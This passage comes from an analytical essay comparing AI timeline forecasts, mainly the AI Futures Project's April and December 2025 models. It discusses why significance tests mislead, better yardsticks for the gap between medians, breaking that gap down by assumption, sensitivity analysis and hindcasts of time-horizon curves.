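| When does arrival become more likely than not? | Median | 14 months between Kokotajlo and Halstead |
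| Will it happen before a fixed deadline? | Probability by that date | 78%, 49% and 37% by the end of 2028 |
| Might we still be waiting long after that? | Probability left after a late date | 1%, 19% and 31% after 2035 |
| At what date do the forecasters disagree most? | Largest vertical gap, with its date | 29 points in mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and Halstead |
| How much longer does one expect to wait, within a planning period? | Area up to the end of that period | 2.0 years up to the end of 2035 for the same two |
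| Would the arrival date itself tell us whose forecast was better? | Overlap | 69% for the same two, so often only weakly |

The table omits the mode because the most likely month can fall well outside the most likely year, and a slight change in the curve can move either a long way. The mode does suit a scenario such as *AI 2027*, which needs one definite year.

The probabilities by two or three fixed dates are the best choice for a reader who wants only a few numbers, because every forecast has them and not every forecast has a median. Among the models that Epoch AI reviewed, the one based on biological computation has a median of 2052, and one that counts scientific insights does not reach 50% before the year 3000. The gap between those dates is more than 900 years, which is not a useful number. The two models' probabilities by 2050 are 47% and 8%, which is also a large disagreement but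 one that a reader can interpret.

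## Is the gap between the medians large?

The medians of the April and December 2025 models are five years apart. Whether that gap is large depends on what one compares it with. Scientists often use a significance test to compare a difference between two groups with the difference that chance alone could produce. For two timeline models, the result of such a test depends mostly on how many simulations someone runs.

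### Why a significance test is the wrong tool

The runs of a model are random, so a median calculated from a limited number of them is slightly off. Suppose somebody makes 10,000 runs. About half will fall before the model's true median, the one that endless runs would give. The exact number varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, so the share is typically off by half a percentage point. If F(t) rises by 10 points a year near the median, half a point corresponds to a twentieth of a year, or 18 days. This typical error is called the standard error, and for a median it is

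1 / (2 f(m) √n),

where n is the number of runs and f(m) is the density at the median, meaning the steepness of F there.

If two models have the same density and the same number of runs, the standard error of the gap between their medians is √2 times as large. A conventional test calls a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Two identical models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. With a density of 0.1 per year, the test works out as follows:

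| Runs per model | Standard error of each median | Smallest gap that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 | 8 weeks | 5 months |
| 5,000 | 26 days | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 | 18 days | 7 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 2 days | 5 days |

With 10,000 runs of each model, a three-month gap easily passes a significance test. Its p-value, the probability that identical models would produce a gap at least that large, is about 0.0004. With a million runs each, a ten-day gap passes too, though hardly anybody would change a plan because of ten days. The five-year gap between the April and December models would be dozens of standard errors wide even with 10,000 runs, but that doesn't help us decide whether five years is a lot.

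Ecologists had this argument about their own simulations a decade earlier. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (2014), White, Rassweiler and colleagues objected that anyone can make the p-value as small as they like by adding runs, and that the test checks whether the two models could be identical when the programmer already knows they are not. Two models with different formulas will almost always give at least slightly different results, so a test that finds no difference has used too few runs.

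White and colleagues' main example was a simulation of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs. The modellers had tried three formulas for how lobsters hunt, running each 8,000 times. The test gave a p-value below one in a thousand trillion, but the modellers looked at the results and concluded that the choice of formula made little difference to the reef. White and colleagues agreed with ignoring the p-value but thought judging by eye was a poor replacement. They recommended measuring the size of the difference and deciding beforehand what size would matter. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically* (2014), independently reached a similar conclusion about simulations in the social sciences.

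This doesn't rule out using the statistics that a test computes. White and colleagues accepted the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two curves, as long as nobody attaches a p-value to it.

### More runs do not add evidence

Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018), in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, accepted the mathematics of this criticism but thought it missed the main problem. Unlike a measurement, which adds a fact about the world, a simulation run only draws another number from a distribution that somebody has already written into the program.

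They demonstrated this with two samples of 50 numbers from the same bell curve. They fitted a model to each sample, and the two models differed slightly by chance. A significance test found no difference between the models when they drew 50 new numbers from each, but it found one when they drew 500, even though both models described the same process.

They also described an imaginary barber who is thinking of hiring a second barber. He tries one out for a day, builds a simulation from that day's haircuts and runs it 1,000 times. He then tests whether the larger shop will be profitable and gets a p-value of 0.001. If the trial day was unusually good, all 1,000 runs repeat the same error. Reporting the size of the improvement instead of the p-value wouldn't help, because it comes from the same day.

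The five-year gap between the medians is a difference between the outputs of two models. How much we can learn from it about the future depends on the evidence for the models' inputs and formulas.

Some researchers still defend the tests. Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, worried that simulations were run too few times. They reviewed 69 articles containing 75 simulations of interacting individuals, such as a firm's employees. They judged that 42 of the simulations had too few runs to detect a small effect reliably, and they could not do the calculation for another 19. Only one article had used such a formal calculation to choose the number of runs. Some of these simulations are slow, and a few researchers had made ten runs or fewer for each setting.

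Their warning would apply to a timeline model with 100 runs, where a one-year gap could easily be noise. More runs would reduce that noise. If the probability density at the median is 0.1 per year, 3,600 runs are enough to bring the median's standard error down to one month. Once the error is a small fraction of the gap, neither more runs nor a significance test will show whether the gap matters.

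A significance test makes sense when "no difference" is a serious possibility. Hofmann and colleagues gave the example of random-number generators, which specialists test on samples of up to 100 million numbers because even a tiny bias would be a defect. A modeller could do the same after rewriting a timeline model in another programming language. The old and new programs should give the same distribution, so even a ten-day gap between their medians, if statistically significant, would point to a mistake in the code.

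### What the published intervals cover

A forecast can be wrong because the model was run too few times, or because its inputs or structure were wrong. The AI Futures Project's 80% intervals mainly cover uncertainty about the inputs. They leave out the error from a limited number of runs, which matters little for the medians but more for the late percentiles, where the curve is flatter. They also leave out most of the uncertainty about structure.

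The April model's interval for the Superhuman Coder ran from October 2025 to 2039. It allowed for different doubling times, required horizons and other inputs. It also covered one structural choice, since Lifland and Jurkovic randomized whether successive doublings would get shorter, get longer or stay the same. But every run used the same formula for how research effort turns into progress.

A month later, Lifland changed that formula to better account for diminishing returns, which alone delayed the median by 13 months. Together with smaller changes, this moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the end of the interval from 2039 to 2052. The new median was well inside the old interval, but only because the interval was wide for other reasons. An interval also can't account for a mistake that nobody has noticed. For example, the authors later found a programming error that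 had moved the median of their second, more elaborate April model by about nine months.

The December model treats the rate at which doublings get shorter as an uncertain input, so its interval covers this part of the structure in finer detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the model's forecast by hand to account for what it leaves out. Lifland moved the 90th percentile for the Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo shifted the whole forecast later by one year and then widened it in both directions.

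The August 2026 forecasts cover more of the structure because they combine results based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. But all three methods use the same model of how computing power and automated research drive progress, so an error in that model would shift their results together. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

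Another way to explore structural uncertainty is to build a different model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the December model. It doesn't use time horizons, and AI in it never fully automates AI research. Its median for automating more than 99% of that research is 2032. Kwa concluded that the December model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

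The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because Kwa left out the accelerating growth that makes many of the December model's dates early. But Kwa's model is based on the December one and forecasts a slightly different milestone. It took about 15 hours to build and write up, and Kwa put little weight on its exact dates.

### Four better yardsticks

The table applies four other measures to the April and December models' forecasts for the Superhuman Coder, both using Lifland's inputs. A is the April model, B is the December model, m is a median, and q10 and q90 are the 10th and 90th percentiles.

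| Yardstick | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position of one median in the other forecast | F_B(m_A) and F_A(m_B) | 9% and about 79% |
| Chance that a date drawn from A precedes one drawn from B | ∫ f_A(t) × (1 − F_B(t)) dt | About 77% |
| Gap divided by spread | (m_B − m_A) / (q90 − q10) | About 0.36 with A's spread, 0.14 with B's |
| Gap against an alternative input | (m_B − m_A) / (change in a model's median when the input changes) | About 1 for exponential growth |

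The authors published the 9%. The other results are estimates made by treating each half of a forecast as half of a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier comparison of curves. The late tail of the December forecast is taken from its output for the Automated Coder, which had its 90th percentile in 2062.

One way to judge the gap is to check where each model's median falls in the other's forecast. The December model gives a 9% chance that the Superhuman Coder arrives before August 2027, the April model's median, so an arrival that early would be unusual but not astonishing if the December model is right. The April model gives about a 21% chance of arrival after the December median of around August 2032. The two percentages differ because the April forecast has a long late tail, while the early side of the December forecast is short. It is therefore best to report both.

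Part of the gap also exists because the April forecast is older. The April model had put roughly a sixth of its probability before the end of 2025, and those dates had passed without a Superhuman Coder by the time the December model came out. Excluding those dates, with the model otherwise unchanged, moves the April median to about spring 2028 and shrinks the gap to a little over four years.

One way to compare two forecasts is to pair every simulation run of one model with every run of the other and count how often the first model's run is earlier. If the first model's runs give 2027, 2029 and 2034, and the second's give 2028, 2032 and 2040, the first is earlier in six of the nine pairs, or 67%. A tie counts as half, and a run that never reaches the milestone counts as later than any date. A result of 50% means neither forecast tends to be earlier.

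For the April and December models the result is about 77%, or about 73% after removing the dates that had passed. A date drawn at random from the December model would therefore be earlier than one drawn from the April model about a quarter of the time. The 77% is not the chance that the April model is right, since the real milestone will have only one date.

One way to judge the gap between the medians is to divide it by the spread of a forecast. Psychology and medicine commonly use the standard deviation for this, but a timeline forecast with a long tail or a chance of "never" may have no useful standard deviation. The length of the 80% interval can be used instead. The April interval is about 14 years long and the December one about 35, so the same five-year gap is about 36% of the April interval but only 14% of the December one.

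The late tail causes most of this difference, although the April median lies on the early side of the December forecast. It is more informative to compare the gap with only the side of each forecast that faces the other median. The December model's 10th percentile is about five years before its median, so the gap is about as long as that side. The gap is about 0.4 times the 12 years between the April model's median and its 90th percentile.

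**Gap against an alternative input.** The last measure compares the gap between the two models with how far one model's forecast moves when one of its inputs is replaced. The replacement has to be one that an informed person would defend, since an absurd one could make any gap look small. Exponential growth of time horizons qualifies, because Lifland gave it a 45% chance in April 2025 and Jurkovic 50%. When Kokotajlo put it into the December model and kept the other inputs fixed, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, a shift as large as the gap between the two models.

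Whether the gap is large depends on which other inputs change at the same time. Assuming exponential growth and the faster recent doubling time of about four months, Kokotajlo got 2030, only about a year later than the original result. But METR found that changing only the input for how quickly doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. The five-year gap is about a quarter of that range, though Kwa thought the model was more sensitive to this input than it should be.

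Changing the forecaster can have as much effect as changing the model. In April 2025, the more elaborate model gave a median of 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with those of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch. The gap between the April and December models also depends on whose inputs they use. One author, replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, described their own shift as "more like from 2027 to 2029".

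A five-year gap is therefore substantial by the first two measures but ordinary by the last, because people who agree on the model can end up just as far apart if they disagree about a single input.

### Do wide distributions make every gap look small?

One objection is that these measures reward vagueness. A forecaster who spreads probability over a century can claim to agree with almost anyone, because almost every other median will fall inside the interval.

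The objection is right about the length of the interval. Lifland's adjusted December forecast for the Automated Coder had an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085, about 58 years. The ratio of a five-year gap to that interval falls to 0.09, mostly because Lifland became less sure about the second half of the century. The 9% figure doesn't have this weakness because it depends only on how much of the December model's probability is before August 2027. Moving probability from 2060 to 2080 would leave it unchanged.

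Forecasts with wide intervals can also disagree sharply about a particular date. The April model gives a 50% chance by August 2027, and the December model gives 9%. The April figure is still about 40% after removing the dates that had passed. A company deciding in early 2026 whether to be ready by August 2027 would have faced very different risks under the two models, even though their 80% intervals overlap for about twelve years.

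Much of the width may also come from uncertainty that the two models share. Suppose each model has an 80% interval of 30 years, and one model's date is always exactly two years later than the other's when both receive the same inputs. The gap divided by the spread is only 0.07, and if we drew a date from each model independently, the later model's date would often come first, even though it is always later when the inputs match.

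One can find such a disagreement by giving both models the same random draw of every input they share, subtracting one date from the other, and repeating this for thousands of draws. The differences show how far apart the models are once the shared uncertainty has cancelled out. If nearly all of them are positive, the gap is systematic, even if both forecasts are wide. The two models' runs at median inputs, which are five or three and a quarter years apart, come close to a single such pair. Some of that gap comes from changes to the inputs, because the group revised several of its estimates between April and December.

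Forecasters who widen an interval beyond what they believe, only to avoid contradicting anyone, expect a worse score under a proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic score. If both forecasters' wide intervals are sincere, it is fair to call the gap between their medians small when it is small relative to that width, because neither forecaster claims to know the date to within five years.

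## Which assumptions produce the gap?

With every input at its middle value, the April 2025 model gives January 2027 for the Superhuman Coder, and the December 2025 model gives December 2031. To find out what causes those five years, a modeller can turn one model into the other, one assumption at a time:

1. List the assumptions on which the two models differ.
2. Run the earlier model unchanged and write down its date.
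3. Replace one assumption with the later model's version, run the model again and record how far the date moves.
4. Keep that change, replace the next assumption, and continue until none of the old ones remain.

The last run should give the later model's date. If it doesn't, the list of assumptions is incomplete or one of the programs contains a mistake. Some assumptions have no counterpart to replace. For example, the April model left out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, so the modeller has to add a component instead of changing a number.

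### The authors' breakdown of the five years

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides up the gap as follows, using Lifland's inputs for both models:

| Change between April and December | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
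| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | About 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes, one of which is diminishing returns. The April model treated software research as though it never got harder. If AI doubled the pace of research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the December model, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

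research effort / S^β,

where S is the efficiency reached so far and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces only half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient. Doubling the effort therefore speeds up progress at first, but the benefit fades as S rises.

The other cause is the assumption about how much AI speeds up research before the milestone. In the April model, an AI halfway to the Superhuman Coder gives half the speed-up, with both measured on logarithmic scales. If a Superhuman Coder made research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it three times as fast. The December model gives much smaller speed-ups before the milestone. A programming error caused half of this difference, and the choice of a more optimistic method caused the other half. The error therefore probably accounts for less than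 one of the two years.

New input estimates account for one year of the gap, and 0.6 years of that reflects data showing that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the April model's middle inputs implied. The new estimates leave out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success, which would have pointed toward faster growth.

The breakdown also depends on which version of the April model it starts from. It uses the version in which doublings get shorter, because the December model's median inputs include a similar assumption. Starting from the version with equal doublings would leave only three and a quarter years to explain. The list would then need another entry for the shape of the curve, and the existing four figures could change too.

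### Why the order of replacement matters

How much of the gap we attribute to each assumption can depend on the order in which we change them. Suppose one forecaster thinks a milestone is 16 doublings of the time horizon away and that each takes 4.5 months, for a wait of 72 months. Another expects 10 doublings of 9 months each, for a wait of 90 months. If we start from the 72-month forecast and change the number of doublings first, that change shortens the wait by 27 months. If we change the doubling time first, changing the number of doublings then shortens the wait by 54 months. The total gap is 18 months in either order.

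For example, Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. When its model calculates the share of tasks that AI can do, it weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The date of full automation depends on how much effective compute such an AI needs and how fast effective compute grows, partly with AI's help. With Davidson's chosen inputs, the date was about 2040.

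In 2025 John Crox re-ran the model with newer data, as Alexander (2026) recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to more than tenfold, following measurements by Epoch AI. He also assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. The second change cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000.

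| | Old estimate of current automation | New estimate of current automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Old growth rates** | 2040 | 2032 |
| **New growth rates** | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

To do arithmetic with these dates, take 2040 and 2032 as the middle of each year and "late" as October. The new growth rates alone bring the date forward by 5.7 years, and the new estimate of current automation alone by 8.0 years. These add up to 13.7 years, but both changes together bring the date forward by only 11.7. The difference of 2.0 years is the interaction between them. (Because two of the dates are known only to the year, the true figure could be anything from about one year to three.)

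The two assumptions interact because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. Davidson's model starts in 2022, so the original wait was 18.5 years. The new growth rates alone multiply that wait by 0.69, and the new automation estimate alone multiplies it by 0.57. Multiplying the wait by both gives 7.3 years, or early 2029, which is close to the actual result with both changes. Most of the interaction therefore disappears if one compares waiting times as ratios. This comparison is worth trying before looking for a deeper explanation of why two assumptions interact.

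Anyone who wants an answer in years can average over the possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among members of a group.

| Assumption | Years earlier if replaced first | Years earlier if replaced second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Current automation | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

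The averages add up to 11.7 years, as they should. Crox replaced the growth rates first and attributed about half of the change to them, which is correct for that order. In the other order, the growth rates account for just under a third of the change. The average over the two orders is 40%.

Testing every order in which n assumptions can be replaced takes 2ⁿ model runs. Four assumptions, for example, can be replaced in 24 orders but need only 16 runs, because the date depends on which assumptions have been replaced, not on the order of replacement. The 33 inputs of the December model would need more than eight billion runs, so in practice a modeller would combine related inputs into a few groups or try a random sample of orders.

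The breakdown of the five-year gap gives one figure for each change, and those figures probably also depend on the order in which the changes are applied. Growth in computing power slows further into the future, so the slowdown would delay an arrival in 2027 less than an arrival in 2031. It would therefore look less important if it were applied first than if it were applied last.

### Combinations that nobody believes

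Replacing assumptions one at a time can create models that neither side would defend. Kokotajlo put exponential growth of time horizons into the December model, which delayed the predicted date by five years, but he wasn't sure he should have kept the other inputs fixed. As time horizons are usually understood, an AI that beats humans at coding tasks of any length has an infinite one, which exponential growth never reaches. Someone who assumes exponential growth therefore needs a different definition of a time horizon, and probably a different required horizon. It makes more sense to replace the growth curve and the required horizon together, as one assumption.

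Changing one assumption can move a forecast earlier or later, depending on what else stays fixed. In Davidson's report, a fast takeoff means a short interval between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate them all. If the computation needed to train AGI is fixed, a faster takeoff brings AGI later, because the systems that come before it are less useful for research. Crox instead fixed how much AI can automate today, in which case a smaller distance between partial and full automation brings AGI sooner.

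Both breakdowns also use a single run for each combination of assumptions, so they explain the gap between two runs, not the gap between two full forecasts. This makes little difference for the April and December models, because both gaps are about five years. But a single run can give a date years away from the full forecast's median. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median across all simulation runs of Davidson's model is 2045, five years later than the date from Davidson's chosen inputs. To explain a gap between two medians, a modeller would need to make thousands of runs at every step of the breakdown and record the median each time. The 90th percentile would need its own breakdown, since an assumption that hardly affects the median can still create a long tail.

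### Which inputs could move the date?

In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller varies one input over its plausible range and records how the result changes. The other inputs can stay fixed or vary at random. Kwa varied them at random in the simpler model published by METR, which had a median of 2032. Of its eight inputs, the two that affected the result most were β (the rate at which software improvements get harder to find) and how much more capable AI has to become to automate a given further share of the work.

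Neither β nor the pace of automation produced a very late date by itself. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median was 2034. The pace of automation pushed the median to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation required AI to become more than 37 times as efficient. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need unfavourable values of both, a combination that analysts can easily miss if they vary one input at a time.

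How much research output depends on labour rather than computing power is also very uncertain, but this assumption had little effect because both grew very fast in the model.

A sensitivity analysis identifies inputs that could move a model's date, but those inputs may not explain why the date differs from another model's. If two models share an influential assumption, replacing one's version with the other's changes nothing. The December model is extremely sensitive to how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier. Yet new estimates of all the inputs, including this one, explain only about one of the five years between the April and December models, partly because both central runs assume that doublings get easier.

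Very different assumptions can also produce nearly the same date. In a reply to a reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one commenter moved the forecast for the Automated Coder to January 2040 by making time horizons grow almost exponentially. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave December 2039. Two forecasters with these settings would seem to agree, but new data on the doubling time could separate their forecasts by years.

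### How Bio Anchors missed its most important input

The quality of a sensitivity analysis depends on the ranges the modeller tries. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls its own ranking of the inputs to Davidson's model "superficial". An analysis can go wrong even when the modeller is open about the weak points, as a well-known earlier forecast shows.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. It then projected when somebody could afford that much, allowing for cheaper computation, higher spending and better algorithms. The median forecast was in the early 2050s. The report gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the date Alexander considered the typical forecast in 2026.

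Alexander reports, using Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data, that effective compute actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. The computation used to train leading models grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit three times as productive. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, when they improved by 200%.

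Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected. That may be a slip, because it is the same figure as the measured growth in computation alone, and the original settings of Davidson's model come to about 2.5-fold. Fortunately, the main conclusion doesn't depend on which is right. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms can be added, and the order of replacement makes no difference. With an expected total of 3.6-fold, algorithms account for

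ln(3.0 / 1.3) / ln(10.7 / 3.6) = 77%

of the error in the growth rate. With 2.5-fold, they account for 58%.

An error in a growth rate compounds every year. In Alexander's account, AI needed about a trillionfold increase (twelve orders of magnitude) in effective compute. This takes 30 years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 22 years at 3.6-fold, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the compute required matters much less, moving the date by two and a half years at the slowest of these rates and by about one year at the fastest.

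Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The estimate relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of programs that classify images. The computation needed to match one early program halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on it directly, the way they could on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and image classification was an easy task by then.

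Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency had single values instead of distributions, and that this made the forecast overconfident. Alexander thought a formal analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial if Cotra had used distributions.

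Testing a range of rates might have helped, but only if the range was wide enough. The fastest progress in any of the evidence Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year, so a modeller who tried every rate in that evidence would still have stopped well short of threefold. When an input has a large effect and little evidence behind it, the range tested should extend beyond the few available figures.

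Alexander concluded that one badly estimated input can ruin an otherwise good forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra's serious error was in a different input from the one he blamed, her estimate of how much computation AGI requires.

The re-run of Davidson's model gives this objection some support. Alexander attributes its new date of about 2030 to Epoch AI's figures, but on their own these moved the date only to late 2034. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the lower requirement for full automation brought the date forward by 7.0 years and Epoch AI's figures by 4.7. But the lower requirement comes from a rough guess that AI could do 2.5% of research tasks in 2024. Although the growth of computing power can be measured every year, nobody can measure the true requirement until somebody builds an AI capable of full automation.

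### Which parts of a gap can data close?

New data should narrow a disagreement about a measurable input, but forecasters who disagree about a structural assumption, such as the shape of a growth curve, can accept all the same data and still expect different dates.

About two years of the five-year gap between the April and December models' forecasts come from inputs that are measurable, at least in principle: growth in time horizons and in the leading company's computing power and staff. The other three years come from changes to how the model works. The forecasters said these improvements had changed their views more than new evidence had.

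Part of that three-year gap comes from acknowledged mistakes rather than live disagreement. The authors hadn't realised that the April model ignored diminishing returns, and nobody defends a programming error. A reader deciding how much weight to give each model can discard that part and consider only the differences where an informed person could still prefer the older assumption.

The same belief can also enter one model as an input and another as part of its structure. FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to the April forecast but expected later dates than the AI Futures Project did. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gives slow experiments as one reason, since researchers may wait weeks or months for results before they know what to try next. In the April forecast, FutureSearch's forecasters could express some of this doubt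 by choosing more cautious inputs. The December model has a separate component for the computing power that experiments use. This component doesn't capture all of FutureSearch's concern, but it gives the two sides something more specific to measure and argue about.

Some structural differences are almost impossible to see in current data, even when they determine whether a model ever predicts full automation. Kwa's model and the December model both use an S-shaped curve to relate AI's capability to the share of work it can automate. Kwa's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, while the December model's curve for coding approaches 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite level of capability. If the two curves had the same slope and position, Kwa's would give 50% when the December model's gave 52.5%, and no survey of programmers is accurate enough to tell these apart. When the December curve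 reached 100%, Kwa's would be at 95%.

Steady growth can also hide a structural difference. Another reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* questioned whether time horizons should depend on effective compute or simply on the calendar. Someone replied by citing a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which compared a rule in which costs fall steadily over time with one in which they fall as total production rises. Both fitted almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially, at a steady rate over time. In AI, the equivalent rules would give different forecasts only if investment sped up or slowed down sharply.

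Sometimes forecasters can get around a structural dispute by choosing a different quantity to extrapolate. Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift to their model in August 2026 partly because people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the time-horizon curve. A simple version of the method needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

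log₂(19) × 5 months = 21 months,

so the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. If programmers were already four times as fast, as an internal survey at Anthropic suggested in April 2026, the wait would be 13 months. If the Automated Coder needed an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would be 25 months.

These changes move the date by months, whereas the shape of the time-horizon curve can move it by two decades. The method still assumes that the gain grows exponentially. The authors expect somewhat faster growth, but they think this matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much AI speeds up programmers now and how quickly that is changing. Companies could measure both with repeated experiments on their own staff.

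## Does each model behave sensibly, fit the past and belong to a kind that has worked before?

A reader can test a disputed time-horizon curve by giving it extreme inputs, running it over past years, and looking at how similar forecasts have turned out elsewhere. These tests are possible even if new data don't settle the curve's shape before the milestone arrives.

### A curve that reaches infinity

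In one version of the April 2025 model, to which Lifland gave a 45% chance, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The original write-up described this rule in words. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned it into a formula. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.)

Call the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on, and the first n of them together take

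t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a period of T₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, that period is 45 months. Counted from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Solving for n gives the horizon at any earlier time, starting from H₀:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

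With the model's inputs, the formula is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). When t is more than 45 months, it gives complex numbers, which can't be lengths of time.

The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months however capable AI is today. A Reddit user showed how odd this is by cutting the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for the Superhuman Coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

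The cut adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve, they delay the milestone by only eight months, because the last doublings before the curve reaches infinity take almost no time. The median moved much further than the most likely date because about half the runs used other growth curves.

The AI Futures Project replied that the test changed one input when it should have changed two. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a far weaker AI should also have a far longer doubling time. Going back 36 doublings from 4.5 months by the same rule gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the horizon then takes 163 years to reach infinity. So the nanosecond result doesn't refute the curve, but it does show that anyone who changes the starting horizon should change the doubling time too.

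The reply leaves a more practical problem. Lifland's wide range for the required horizon, from one month of work to 1,200 years, hardly matters on the accelerating curve:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed from 15 minutes | Wait with equal doublings | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
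| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

These waits leave out AI's help with research and the time needed to make the system cheap and fast. Lifland's whole range spans more than five years if every doubling takes the same time, but only 13 months on the accelerating curve. So anyone who accepts the curve has nearly settled the date, even without knowing what a Superhuman Coder requires.

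The date then depends on T₀ and α. The wait for a 10-year horizon would be 51 months if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each were 15% shorter. Yet the April model fixed α at 10% in every accelerating run. titotal considered this a serious omission, and Lifland's revised version treated α as uncertain.

Whether a time horizon can sensibly be infinite depends on what it measures. titotal objected that, read literally, an infinite horizon means a task that a human could finish only with unlimited time. The AI Futures Project defines the horizon relative to people, which allows it to be infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned that possibility in April 2025 without endorsing it. By the end of the year, Lifland thought the 45% chance given to accelerating growth had been too low.

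The December model uses the same kind of curve, with a middle value of 8% instead of 10%. The curve then reaches infinity at 12.5 times the distance to the first doubling, measured in effective compute rather than months. The date therefore moves later if growth in computing power slows, which makes more sense than a fixed deadline. Lifland also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without checking what the answers meant for the formula. These estimates implied that the curve speeds up too early, since Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin only at horizons of weeks to months. The group kept the formula because it found no equally simple one that fitted the estimates better.

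A test of extremes has to include values that could break the model. In the more elaborate April model, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI scores on a research benchmark would level off at 2.0, and reported that limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But the model forecast when AI would score 1.5, and all of those limits are higher. As titotal pointed out, a limit of 1.4 would mean that AI never reached 1.5. In practice the limit did not affect the forecast, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for reaching 1.5 instead of using the fitted curve. The AI Futures Project later made this clearer in its write-up.

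### Running the model backwards

A hindcast runs a model over a past period and compares the results with what happened. The time-horizon formula is simple enough to hindcast by hand, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. GPT-3 came out 57 months earlier and GPT-3.5 about 35 months earlier.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
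| Equal doublings of 4.5 months | 0.14 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |

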